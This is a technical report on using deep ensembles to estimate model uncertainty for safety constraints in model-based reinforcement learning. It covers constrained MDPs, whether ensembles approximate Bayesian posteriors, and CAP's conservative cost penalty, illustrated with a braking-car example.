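# Deep ensembles as approximate posteriors for constraint satisfaction in model-based safe reinforcement learning

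## Safety constraints, learned models and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. For example, a robot should reach its goal quickly without hitting anyone. In much of this work, the agent has a learned model of its environment, which it uses to predict the results of a plan before trying it. The model is never exactly right, so a plan that seems safe in the model may be dangerous in reality. Researchers therefore want to quantify how wrong the model might be. They usually do this by training a group of neural networks, called a deep ensemble, on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. Determining how far a safety constraint can rely on this disagreement takes both mathematics and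 experiments.

### The constrained decision problem

At each time step the environment is in some state s, which for a car might be its position and speed. The agent picks an action a, such as a braking force, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. Each step yields a reward r(s, a) for progress on the task and, separately, a cost c(s, a) for harm, which is never negative. An episode is one run of T steps from a starting state. Adding up the rewards over an episode, and averaging over everything random in it, gives the expected reward J_r(π). The same sum for costs gives J_c(π). A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

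maximise J_r(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) = E[c(s_0, a_0) + c(s_1, a_1) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})].

Here d is the cost budget. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiment with a small remote-controlled race car, the cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions with an obstacle made of tyres. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a version in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that has no fixed end and gives later costs less weight.

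One could instead drop the constraint and subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. But Bista (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still accept one if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. With a separate budget for harm, extra reward cannot justify exceeding the budget.

### Three requirements that go by the name of safety

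The budget limits an average, whereas a chance constraint requires the probability that an episode contains any unsafe event to be at most some δ, say 5%. A limit at every state is stricter still, requiring the cost of each step to stay below a threshold with certainty. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven formulations in the literature, and these three are the most easily confused.

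A warehouse robot runs episodes of 100 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in contact with a shelf, with a budget of d = 1. One policy brushes a shelf for a single step in every episode. Its expected cost is exactly 1, so it meets the budget, but it fails the 5% chance constraint because its probability of contact is 100%. Another policy touches nothing in 98 episodes out of 100 and gets wedged against a shelf for 50 steps in the other two. Its expected cost is also 0.02 × 50 = 1, and it passes the chance constraint because it makes contact in only 2% of episodes. Both policies would break a rule against ever touching a shelf. Vignola and colleagues warn that their own guarantee, a limit on expected cost, does not ensure that any particular run stays within the budget. The second policy is an example, since each episode in which the robot gets wedged incurs 50 times the budget.

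A small enough budget closes part of this gap. The expected number of unsafe steps is never lower than the probability of at least one, so, as Wachi and colleagues show, a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps enforces a 5% chance constraint. This budget is stricter than the chance constraint, since it also rules out the policy that gets wedged in only 2% of episodes. The argument requires a cost that counts unsafe steps; a low average of kinetic energy lost could come from many light knocks or from one rare crash. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that, for keeping a robot in a safe region over a whole episode, a constraint on a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic requirement but is not equivalent to it.

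With d = 0, the CMDP's constraint applies at every state. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that because costs cannot be negative, a policy with zero expected cost never visits an unsafe state. This requirement may be too strict. The proofs of Vignola and colleagues and of Wendl and colleagues both assume Gaussian noise in every transition, which gives every region of states a nonzero probability. Under that assumption, no policy can rule out reaching an unsafe region, so a guarantee has to concern an average or a probability.

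### Learning a model and planning in it

Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards and costs that the agent has met. Model-based methods run a loop:

1. Fit a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, to all the transitions recorded so far.
2. Plan in the model, by comparing the predicted outcomes of many candidate actions or policies.
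3. Act in the real environment.
4. Add the new transitions to the data and return to the first step.

To predict several steps ahead, the model's predictions are fed back into it, producing a predicted sequence of states called a rollout. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018), the planner searches for the best sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, executes only the first, and then plans again from the state the system actually reached.

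The loop needs fewer real trials than model-free learning, partly because each transition gives the model a whole next state to learn from, while a model-free learner may get little more than a single reward. Old data also stay useful when the task changes, because the dynamics do not depend on the reward, and one real transition can support many planning updates. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that learning the dynamics takes fewer samples than learning the policy.

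The saving depends heavily on the setting. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Chua and colleagues needed 8 times fewer samples than one standard model-free method (Soft Actor-Critic) and 125 times fewer than another (Proximal Policy Optimization). *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a factor of 100 or more over two model-free methods, though with a simple model whose form came from known physics. Gains on physical robots can be smaller. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) supplemented a robot arm's real experience with video predictions from a learned model. Average success over five manipulation tasks rose from 56% to 82%, and training steps fell from 56,000 to 23,000. Physical interaction fell by only 23%, which is still useful because every real trial risks damage.

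### How a small error becomes a collision

A small error in a learned model can make a plan that is predicted to be safe end in a crash. For example, a car approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second with its brakes fully on has a stopping distance of v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the learned model implies a friction of 0.70, the predicted stopping distance is 29.1 metres, and a plan that brakes 30 metres before the obstacle stops with almost a metre to spare. If the true friction is 0.65, about 7% lower, the car needs 31.4 metres and hits the obstacle at 4.2 metres per second, or about 15 kilometres per hour.

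Over a single step of a tenth of a second, the model's speed prediction is off by only about 5 centimetres per second. But each prediction starts from the previous one, so the errors compound, and on a clear road the predicted and real positions would be 2 metres apart by the time the predicted car had stopped. Bista quotes a general result that if the dynamics can multiply the difference between two states by a factor L > 1 per step, a one-step error of ε can grow over H steps roughly in proportion to εL^H/(L − 1). For L = 1.1 and 30 steps, that is about 170 times the original error. This is a worst case, and in many real systems the error grows less.

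Planning makes the effects of model errors worse, because a search over thousands of candidate plans tends to select those whose outcomes the model overrates. For example, a car rewarded for speed brakes as late as its model allows, which leaves no margin for error in the model. The search may also reach states for which there are no data, and *Reinforcement Learning* warns that predictions there can be unreliable.

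Vignola and colleagues observed the effect in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version of their method that enforced the constraint only under the model's mean prediction violated the constraint in both tasks. The version that allowed for model error stayed within the budget throughout training.

### What more data can and cannot remove

The agent cannot predict exactly where the car will stop, for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the environment that more data does not remove. Even on the same road, with the same speed and braking, loose grit and warm tyres shift the stopping point by perhaps ten or twenty centimetres from run to run. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Here the agent does not know the road's friction, and enough hard stops on that road would reduce this uncertainty to almost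 nothing. Chua and colleagues make the same distinction and add that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data.

The standard way to express epistemic uncertainty is Bayesian. One starts with a probability distribution over possible dynamics and updates it with the data to get the posterior. Suppose that after a few gentle stops, which reveal little about the limits of grip, the posterior for friction is normal with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.03. Braking at 30 metres avoids a collision only if friction exceeds about 0.68, so under this posterior the probability of a collision is roughly one in four.

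The road has one friction value, so the car will hit the obstacle either nearly every time or almost never, rather than in one episode out of four. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.3, the expected cost averaged over the posterior is about 0.25, and the plan passes. On the real road, where friction is 0.65, the expected cost is close to 1. The expectation in J_c(π) covers aleatoric randomness under the true dynamics, and also averaging over the agent's uncertainty about those dynamics can hide a policy that fails consistently. Many safe methods therefore require the constraint to hold for every model that is plausible given the data, or for a tractable approximation of that set.

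Any such method relies on the stated uncertainty being about the right size. Suppose the model gives a 95% interval for each predicted stopping distance. Coverage is the fraction of real stops that fall inside their intervals, and calibration is how closely coverage matches the stated 95%. If only 700 of 1,000 stops fall inside, the model is overconfident. Good overall coverage is still weak reassurance, because a model whose intervals contain all 950 stops on dry roads but none of the 50 on wet roads has exactly 95% coverage.

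Proofs in safe reinforcement learning use a much stricter notion of calibration than good coverage on test data. Wendl and colleagues call a model "well-calibrated" if, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within its error bounds at every state and action, in all episodes at once.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A constraint must also specify whether it applies during training or only after deployment. *SB-TRPO* concerns only the final deployed policy and assumes that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where accidents do no harm. That assumption does not hold for an agent that learns on a real road. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as cases where the constraint must hold during training too. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, several of the best-known algorithms for the expected-cost problem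 have no formal safety guarantee either during training or after deployment.

Vignola and colleagues impose the stronger requirement that J_c(π_n) ≤ d for the policy π_n of every training episode n. Wendl and colleagues do the same, on the grounds that poor performance during learning is tolerable but exceeding the cost budget is not. Vignola and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability over the learning process, every policy the agent executes has an acceptable *expected* cost. Each run also involves chance, so an individual run may still exceed the budget even when the guarantee holds.

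When every episode must be safe, the agent relies most on its model early in training, when it has the least data. It cannot let the car skid to learn where skidding happens. It needs some initial knowledge, usually including a policy already known to be safe, and can explore beyond that only as far as its estimate of its epistemic uncertainty allows.

### From data to constraint

Deep ensembles supply that estimate. In the car example, five networks, the members of the ensemble, train separately on the recorded stops and end up with slightly different predictions, equivalent to frictions of 0.66, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.74. The spread is the standard deviation of these predictions, about 0.03. Multiplying it by a confidence multiplier β, here 2, gives an error bound of 0.06, so the planner must allow for a friction as low as 0.64 and a stopping distance of 31.9 metres. A plan's pessimistic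 cost is its predicted cost raised to account for model error. For the plan that brakes at 30 metres, this cost now includes a collision, so the constraint rejects the plan. The car brakes two metres earlier and stops in time.

It stops in time because the true friction, 0.65, happens to lie within the bound. If the five networks had agreed more closely on 0.70, with a spread of 0.01, the same calculation would have approved a stop too late to avoid hitting the tyres.

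## How a deep ensemble is trained and how far it resembles a posterior

How closely five networks agree depends on the data and on how the networks were trained. A widely used training procedure comes from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a method by Chua and colleagues.

### Training the members

Each member of a PETS ensemble takes the current state and action as input. For each coordinate of the state, it outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian distribution over how much that coordinate will change in the next step. The members don't output correlations between coordinates, so none of them can represent, for example, that a car which stops late also tends to swerve.

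Training looks for weights under which the recorded transitions are as probable as possible. For a single coordinate, with y the recorded change, this means minimising the sum over all transitions of

(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ².

The first term penalises errors, though less where σ² is large, and the second penalises large σ². If the squared errors around some input average 0.04, the sum is lowest at σ² = 0.04, so the network learns the typical size of its errors there. This output σ is the learned noise. It is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but it also includes error from whatever the mean has failed to fit. For example, a network too small to represent the jolt of a wheel hitting a kerb will model the jolt as noise.

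The loss does not constrain σ² away from the training data. Chua and colleagues found that σ² occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded in states the model was not trained on, and they got much better behaviour by keeping it between the lowest and highest values it took on the training data.

The members must also differ from one another. PETS starts each from its own random weights and trains it on N transitions drawn at random with replacement from the N recorded, a sample that contains only about 63% of the distinct transitions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which proposed deep ensembles as a measure of uncertainty, found that resampling made its networks worse. It trained every member on all the data and relied on random initial weights and a random order of examples. *Trust the Model When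 It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) does the same for reinforcement learning. In the robot models of *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023), only the initial weights differ between members. The term "deep ensemble" therefore covers procedures that can produce quite different spreads from the same data.

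### Splitting the variance

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the prediction of M members as an equal mixture of their Gaussians. Its mean μ* is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)².

The first sum is the average variance of the learned noise. The second is the variance of the means, which is the spread squared.

In the car example, the five frictions give predicted stopping distances between 27.6 and 30.9 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.09 metres. Suppose each member's learned noise is 0.15 metres. The total variance is then 0.02 + 1.19 = 1.21 square metres, nearly all of it from disagreement between members, and the total standard deviation is 1.10 metres. After several hundred hard stops, the disagreement might shrink to a few centimetres, while the learned noise would stay near 0.15 metres.

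Kim and colleagues use both quantities. While gathering data, their vehicle seeks out states where the ensemble members disagree, because more data will help there. Once deployed, it avoids states where the total uncertainty is high, because a skid does the same damage whether the model lacked data or the gravel was loose.

The formula is arithmetic and holds for any set of Gaussians, but calling its two sums aleatoric and epistemic is an interpretation. If all the members fail to model the same kerb, the first, "aleatoric" sum will contain an error that a better model or more data could remove.

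### Rolling the ensemble forward

A planner needs predictions many steps ahead. PETS makes them by simulating forward from copies of the current state, called particles (20 in the experiments). At each step, the algorithm picks an ensemble member for each particle and samples the particle's next state from that member's Gaussian. A plan's score is its reward averaged over the particles.

Chua and colleagues tried two ways of assigning ensemble members to particles. In TS1, each particle gets a new random member at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same member for the whole rollout.

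The choice between TS1 and TS∞ affects how quickly disagreement builds up. In the car example, the members' friction values differ by about 0.03, which changes the speed by 3 centimetres per second over a tenth of a second of hard braking. Under TS∞, a particle with a low-friction member brakes too weakly at every step, and after 20 steps disagreement alone gives the particles' speeds a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres per second. Under TS1, a particle may brake too weakly at one step and too strongly at the next, so most of the differences cancel and the standard deviation reaches only 0.13 metres per second. TS∞ is correct here because the road has a single friction value. TS1 treats that unknown value as if it changed randomly at every step, which would make the planner's margin too small.

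TS∞ also lets the planner separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty over a whole rollout. When the particles are grouped by ensemble member, the variance within groups is aleatoric and the variance between group averages is epistemic. With 20 particles and five members, each group has only four particles, so some of the variance between averages is still aleatoric.

In the PETS experiments, the type of model affected reward more than the rollout scheme, which had only a minor effect. Ensembles with learned noise did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and single networks without learned noise did worst. The experiments measured average reward but not how far the worst particles stray, which matters more for a constraint. Pan and colleagues also pick a random member at each step, but they keep only the predictions on which the members agree most.

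### What the word "posterior" requires

Kim and colleagues describe the output of their ensemble as the estimated posterior distribution of the next state, and such wording is common. A posterior over a network's weights w, given data D, comes from Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

Here p(w) is the prior, the distribution one assumes before seeing any data, and p(D | w) is the probability of the data if w were right. Bayesian model averaging makes a prediction by averaging the predictions of all possible weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. An ensemble instead averages the predictions of M weight settings and counts each equally, at 1/M, however probable it is. Its training procedure has no explicit prior.

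An ensemble may still match a posterior, and for linear models we can work out exactly when it does. Let the prediction at input x be φ(x)ᵀw, where φ(x) is a vector of p fixed features and w is the weight vector, and let Φ be the matrix whose N rows are the features of the N training points. Each member minimises squared error by gradient descent.

**More data than parameters.** If N is at least p and no feature is redundant, exactly one w minimises the error:

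ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy.

Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. All members trained on the same data therefore end up identical, and the spread is zero everywhere, with five members or five thousand. The posterior is wider. If the observations have noise of variance σ² and the prior is flat, the posterior variance of the prediction at x is

σ² φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x),

which is above zero for any input with a nonzero feature.

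Suppose friction is the only unknown, and four hard stops each give a reading of it with a standard error of 0.06. Every ensemble member converges to the average of the four readings, so the spread between members is zero. The planner's margin, which is β times the spread, is therefore also zero, even though the posterior standard deviation is 0.06/√4 = 0.03.

Resampling mostly fixes this case. Each member now averages a different random selection of the four readings. Over many members, the expected variance of these averages is three quarters of the posterior variance, which gives a spread of about 0.026. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend resampling when training has a single optimum. They omit it for neural networks because these have many local optima, and different initial weights already lead to different solutions.

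**More parameters than data.** Now let p exceed N, and let the data be noiseless. Infinitely many settings of w fit perfectly, and the starting point decides which one gradient descent finds. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to Φᵀ(Φw − y), a combination of the training points' features. Each update moves w only in directions that the data cover. The rest of w keeps its initial value. From initial weights w₀, training ends at

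w∞ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y + (I − P)w₀, where P = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Φ.

The matrix P picks out the directions the data cover. The first term is the same for every member, and the second is the part of the initial weights that training never touched. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ², the members' predictions at x have variance

τ² φ(x)ᵀ(I − P)φ(x).

This is exactly the posterior variance given the same noiseless data when the prior is the distribution of initial weights. The means also match, so each trained member is a random draw from the posterior.

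For example, let friction be w₁ on dry roads and w₁ + w₂ on wet ones, and let the data consist of one dry stop with a measured friction of 0.70. Training moves w₁ to 0.70 and does not change w₂. The members therefore agree about dry roads, but their predictions for wet roads differ by their initial values of w₂, which have standard deviation τ. With τ = 0.05 and β = 2, the planner allows for wet friction between 0.60 and 0.80. If wet friction is actually 0.40, the car will hit something, even though the ensemble has reproduced its posterior perfectly. The error comes from the prior, which here is the distribution of initial weights. People usually choose that distribution so that training runs smoothly.

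Noise spoils the match. Members that fit noisy readings exactly will all agree at the training points, where the posterior still has some variance.

### From linear models to wide networks

The wider a neural network is, the less training changes each weight, and in the limit of infinite width the network's output is effectively a linear function of those changes. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) used this limit in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* to check whether an ensemble has a Bayesian interpretation.

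Whether the ensemble matches a posterior depends on whether two functions, K and Θ, are proportional. K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs of an untrained network at x and x′, taken over random initial weights. Θ(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In the linear model above, K is τ² times Θ, so the ensemble matches the posterior. In a deep network, K equals only the last layer's contribution to Θ. When all layers are trained, the two are not proportional, so even an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks is not a set of draws from a posterior.

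He et al. also proved that, with noiseless data, the variance of a standard ensemble is at least the posterior variance under the prior K and at most the posterior variance under the prior Θ. Whether the ensemble is overconfident therefore depends on which prior one thinks is right, and the theory doesn't determine this.

They then corrected the mismatch by adding to each member a random function that training leaves fixed, with covariance Θ − K. This takes almost no extra computation, and in the infinite-width limit it makes each member an exact draw from the posterior with prior covariance Θ. In a test on 20 noisy points, drawn in two clusters from a one-dimensional curve, the uncertainty of a modified ensemble of ordinary finite networks matched that of the exact posterior. The standard ensemble was more confident, and was overconfident away from the data. In predicting flight delays,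 the modified ensemble did slightly worse than the standard one on flights soon after the training period, but better as conditions drifted.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same mismatch and extends the theory to random network distillation, which takes less compute than an ensemble. This technique trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed, and a large imitation error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. For infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. With a suitably altered target, the errors have the posterior's covariance instead. In simulations with ten training points, the agreement improved as the networks got wider. Dynamics models used in practice have finite width, and Zanger and colleagues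 call the finite-width case, where networks learn features of their own, a critical open question.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and uses the data to find out which. An ensemble instead combines its members into a model more powerful than any of them, which can help when no candidate is true.

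Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, rejected the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian averaging. They argued that because all the members share an architecture and fit the same data, they converge on one explanation as data accumulate, just as a Bayesian average does. They also argued that the purpose of a posterior is to make predictions, which does not require faithful samples from it. The posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks (modes). Networks near one mode tend to make similar predictions, so a few networks from different modes can approximate the Bayesian average better than many from a single mode. On a small regression problem, Wilson and Izmailov compared an ensemble of 50 networks with a near-exact answer from 200 Monte Carlo chains. The ensemble came closer to that answer than variational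 inference, a standard Bayesian approximation that fits a simple distribution around one mode. Variational inference was far too confident in the gaps between data.

This is a persuasive explanation of why ensembles predict well, but it is weaker support for an error bound. The first linear case shows that an ensemble can converge to zero spread while the posterior is still wide. A few well-chosen networks may also give an excellent average prediction without having the right standard deviation, which β multiplies.

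In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the comparison at a much larger scale, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose samples converge to the true posterior if it runs long enough. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, their run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data, spread over 512 specialised processors. The predictive distributions of deep ensembles differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They were about as close to them as those of a Monte Carlo method that needs less computation, and closer than those of variational inference.

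The same experiments showed that a closer approximation to the posterior is not always more useful. The Monte Carlo samples beat an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test photographs. On photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, they did worse than every other method tested, and under heavy corruption even a single ordinary network did better. A robot that meets new conditions is arguably in a situation more like the corrupted photographs. However, these results are for image classifiers. The study's regression tests are closer to dynamics modelling, but they did not include deep ensembles.

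According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Wild and colleagues established a more rigorous link between deep ensembles and variational inference in 2023. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, cites that work and a 2021 paper by D'Angelo and Fortuin for the result that plain ensembles do not converge to the true posterior, however many members they have. Each member ends up at a mode, so the ensemble never represents the uncertainty around the modes. The tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) names this as the main drawback of ensembles, and in its small worked example the ensemble's standard deviation clearly differed from the Monte Carlo one.

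Recent papers still disagree, mostly over terminology, about whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) states that a deep ensemble is "hardly accepted as a Bayesian method", although it may approximate the posterior decently if it has enough sufficiently varied members. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) treats the members as draws from distinct modes and starts a Monte Carlo chain at each one to estimate the uncertainty around it. Neither paper proves that the spread of five ordinary networks equals a posterior standard deviation.

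### Changes that bring ensembles closer

Several modifications try to get a proper posterior out of ensemble training. In *anchoring*, each member has its own random draw w₀ from the prior and pays a penalty for moving away from it. To allow for noise in the data, each member also gets its own copy y′ of the observations, with fresh random noise of variance σ² added. For the linear model with prior variance τ², the member minimises

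‖y′ − Φw‖²/σ² + ‖w − w₀‖²/τ².

The solution is an exact draw from the posterior, whether there are more data points than parameters or fewer. In the four-stop example, with a broad prior, the spread of a large ensemble becomes 0.03 instead of zero. The added noise produces the spread that resampling only approximated, and each member is still trained on all the data.

For neural networks, the result is approximate. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* credits Pearce et al. (2020) with showing that anchored networks approximate Bayesian inference. He et al. prefer to anchor each network at its own initial weights because the linear approximation holds only near those weights. This also avoids storing a second set of weights.

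*Randomised prior functions*, which Osband and colleagues introduced for reinforcement learning, apply the same idea to the network's output. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training makes the sum fit the data. Away from the data, the fixed network still affects the output, and because each member has a different one, the members keep disagreeing there. He and colleagues point out that this method too is exact only for linear models, and that it ignores the difference between K and Θ, which their own added function corrects for. Someone still has to choose the prior in all these versions, and on wet roads a fixed random function with too small a scale fails in the same way as initial weights with too small a τ.

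*Repulsion* makes the members interact during training. The turbulence study *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) calls keeping the members' functions diverse the main difficulty with deep ensembles, because members can collapse to similar ones. Repulsive methods push them apart. Pushing by an arbitrary amount would give an arbitrary spread, so the version of D'Angelo and Fortuin balances two forces. If q is the current distribution of the members, each one moves in the direction

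∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log q(w).

The first term pulls each member towards probable weights, and the second pushes it away from regions where members are crowded. The two terms cancel everywhere only when q, the distribution of the members, equals the posterior. In practice the algorithm has to estimate q from the members, and with five networks and many thousands of weights the estimate is very rough. Two networks with different weights can also compute the same function, so it often makes more sense to push their predictions apart than their weights.

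More elaborate methods have had mixed results so far. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combined ensembles with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and with similar techniques, and in a number of settings came closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than a plain ensemble did. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that once ensembles are large enough, plain ones generally do as well as or better than ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training set. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* likewise reports that methods with convergence guarantees do not beat plain ensembles, perhaps because neural networks have so many modes that independent members can easily find different ones. These results explain why few people use anything more elaborate for prediction. They are less reassuring for a safety constraint,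 because a method can score well on average over ordinary test data and still have too small a spread in the few states where the agent is close to violating the constraint.

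## Adding model uncertainty to the predicted cost

In the car example, the planner calculated how uncertainty about friction could lengthen the stopping distance and lead to a collision. This was easy with one unknown and one obstacle. The state of a simulated running robot has 17 coordinates, and its model may predict all of them slightly wrong at every step. The planner needs to know how far these errors together could raise the total cost above the prediction. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) worked out an answer in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CAP, adds a penalty for model error to the predicted cost of every step.

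### From one-step errors to total cost

CAP uses an infinite-horizon CMDP that discounts a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. Let J_c(π) be the true expected cost of a policy π, and Ĵ_c(π) the cost the learned model predicts. Let V(s) be the true expected cost from state s. Let T(s, a) be the true distribution of the next state, and T̂(s, a) the model's predicted distribution.

Imagine following π in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment after that, and let W_j be the expected cost of this mixed run. W_0 is the true cost, and W_j approaches the predicted cost as j grows. The runs for W_j and W_{j+1} differ in only one transition, the one out of s_j, which is real in the first and predicted in the second. So

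W_j − W_{j+1} = γ^{j+1} Ê[E_T V(s′) − E_T̂ V(s′)].

Here s′ is the state after s_j, drawn from T or T̂, and Ê averages over the states and actions that π reaches in the model. When we add these differences over all j, the intermediate terms cancel and the left side becomes J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π). Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used this argument for rewards in *MOPO*, and Ma and colleagues adapted it to costs.

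V is unknown, so the next step replaces it with a bound. Suppose V never exceeds some number β. Let D(s, a) be the total variation distance between T(s, a) and T̂(s, a), which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The term in brackets is then at most βD, and therefore

J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π) ≤ γβ Ê[D(s_0, a_0) + γD(s_1, a_1) + γ²D(s_2, a_2) + …].

This is the *cost simulation lemma*. CAP's β bounds the cost from any state onwards and is unrelated to the confidence multiplier, which this report also calls β.

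Suppose a function u(s, a) is never smaller than D(s, a). If the planner replaces each cost c with the pessimistic cost c + γβu and the discounted total in the model stays within the budget d, then the true cost J_c(π) is also at most d. The planner can check this total without running the policy in the real environment, because the lemma averages over states reached in the model.

The argument works for any kind of model, but the guarantee depends entirely on u. It no longer holds if u is smaller than D in states that the policy visits.

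### A penalty from visit counts

When there are finitely many states and actions, and the model is a table of observed frequencies, statistics supplies a valid u. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, n(s, a) the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and δ the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. Ma and colleagues prove that

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) · ln(4|S||A|/δ) )

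is large enough everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. Every policy that passes the pessimistic test is then truly within budget.

That covers one round of planning. For a guarantee that holds throughout K training episodes, they allow each episode a failure probability of δ/K, which replaces the logarithm with ln(4K|S||A|/δ). This increases u only slightly. In their test environment, an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, u rises from 8.9/√n for a single episode to 10.3/√n for all 30 training episodes at δ = 0.05.

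The bound is very conservative. If γ = 0.99 and the cost is at most 1 per step, then β = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If u is 0.001 everywhere, the model gets the probability of every event right to within a tenth of a percentage point. The penalty is then 0.99 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.099 per step, and its discounted sum is 9.9. With a budget of 10, a policy passes only if its predicted cost is at most 0.1. If u is 0.01, the discounted sum of the penalty is 99, while the highest possible cost is 100. The penalty is so large because the lemma allows for the worst case, where every mispredicted transition leads to a state that incurs the maximum cost from then on.

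The agent would need about 107 million visits to each of the grid's 256 state-action pairs to bring u down to 0.001. The experiment collected 15,000 transitions, or about 59 per pair if spread evenly. At that count the formula gives u = 1.35, which is above the maximum possible total variation distance of 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained problem may then have no solution. In practice they use κ/√n(s, a), where κ is an adjustable constant. The theorem no longer applies to the fixed values of κ they tried in the grid, from 0.01 to 0.1, because these are at least a hundred times smaller than 10.3.

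### Which distance to use

Total variation is also a poor fit for robots, whose motion is nearly deterministic. Suppose the model mispredicts the car's speed after one step by 5 centimetres per second, and the true randomness has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per second. The two distributions hardly overlap, so D is about 0.99, nearly the same as it would be for a far larger error. The penalty for that single step would be 98.

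The lemma also holds for other distances. If V changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, we can set β to L and use the Wasserstein distance for D. For deterministic dynamics, this is the distance between the predicted and true next states, so the speed error counts as 0.05 metres per second. This version suits ensembles better because their spread has the same units as the state.

L is hard to find. Yu and colleagues consider the assumption generally impossible to verify in their setting, as the example of a collision illustrates. If the car's stopping point were perfectly predictable, moving it by a millimetre could change the cost from 0 to 1, and no finite L would be large enough. With random variation of 15 centimetres in the stopping point, the probability of a collision changes by at most 2.7 per metre, so a finite L exists, but calculating it requires knowing the noise.

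### What replaces u in neural models

For continuous states there are no visit counts, and nobody can calculate D without knowing the true dynamics. CAP borrows a substitute from MOPO, a method for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't collect more. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, training the policy on r(s, a) − λu(s, a). If u really bounded the model error, the return in this penalised model would be a lower bound on the true return. The u that MOPO actually uses is

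u(s, a) = max over members m of ‖σ_m(s, a)‖,

where σ_m is the vector of learned noise that member m outputs for the coordinates of the next state. Yu and colleagues admit that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and advise a larger λ if it underestimates the true error.

CAP uses the same formula when the input is a state vector. It trains five networks as PETS does, but its penalty ignores how much their mean predictions differ. Learned noise is meant to stay the same however much data the agent collects, so the penalty may barely reflect the lack of data that makes the first plans dangerous.

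Yu and colleagues made this choice because they wanted an estimator that reflected both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argued that learned variance can recover the aleatoric kind, while the ensemble improves the estimate of the mean. Taking the maximum over ensemble members adds a little epistemic information when the members disagree about the noise.

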